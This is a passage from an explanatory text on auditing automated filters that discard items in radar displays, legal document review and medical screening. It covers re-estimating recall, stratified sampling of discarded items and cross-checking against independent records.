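Each of these changes makes the last estimate of recall unreliable. ACEDS lists similar causes of error in document review, including changed instructions and new documents that differ from the earlier ones. The filter can be switched back on once it passes an audit under the new conditions. An unexplained jump in the share of items it discards, say from 80% to 90%, calls for the same response, and that share is easy to check every day.

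Operators must still be able to work with the full display when it returns. A crew that has seen only eight aircraft at a time for a year may struggle with 100, so it needs regular practice. A hospital that has cut its radiologists' hours to suit the shorter list can't immediately go back to reading everything.

### Finding kinds of signal that the filter always discards

Random samples often miss small groups, as the 28 documents showed. If 20 of the 80,000 discarded items are drones of a new type, a sample of 2,000 has a 60% chance of containing none of them.

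Designers can use the task analysis to list the kinds of signal that operators need, then count how many of each the filter has passed. If it has never passed a low, slow aircraft on an air route, either none has appeared or the filter discards them all. Designers can find out which by running recorded or simulated examples through the software.

Reviewers can also take separate samples from different groups of discarded items, such as aircraft on air routes, aircraft flying away and aircraft without a score. They can then examine a larger share of small or suspicious groups than a simple random sample would include. The estimate of missed signals has to account for the share examined in each group. If reviewers examine 1,000 items from a group of 10,000 and 1,000 from a group of 70,000, each signal they find counts as ten in the first group and 70 in the second.

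Records that do not depend on the filter can reveal kinds of signal that nobody had listed. Lawyers look for references to documents that the other side has not handed over. A warship's crew can check the screen against radio calls from pilots and contacts reported by other ships. Screening programmes can compare their discarded cases with later diagnoses. Reviewers of the random sample should also report anything that puzzles them, even if it fits no category they were looking for.
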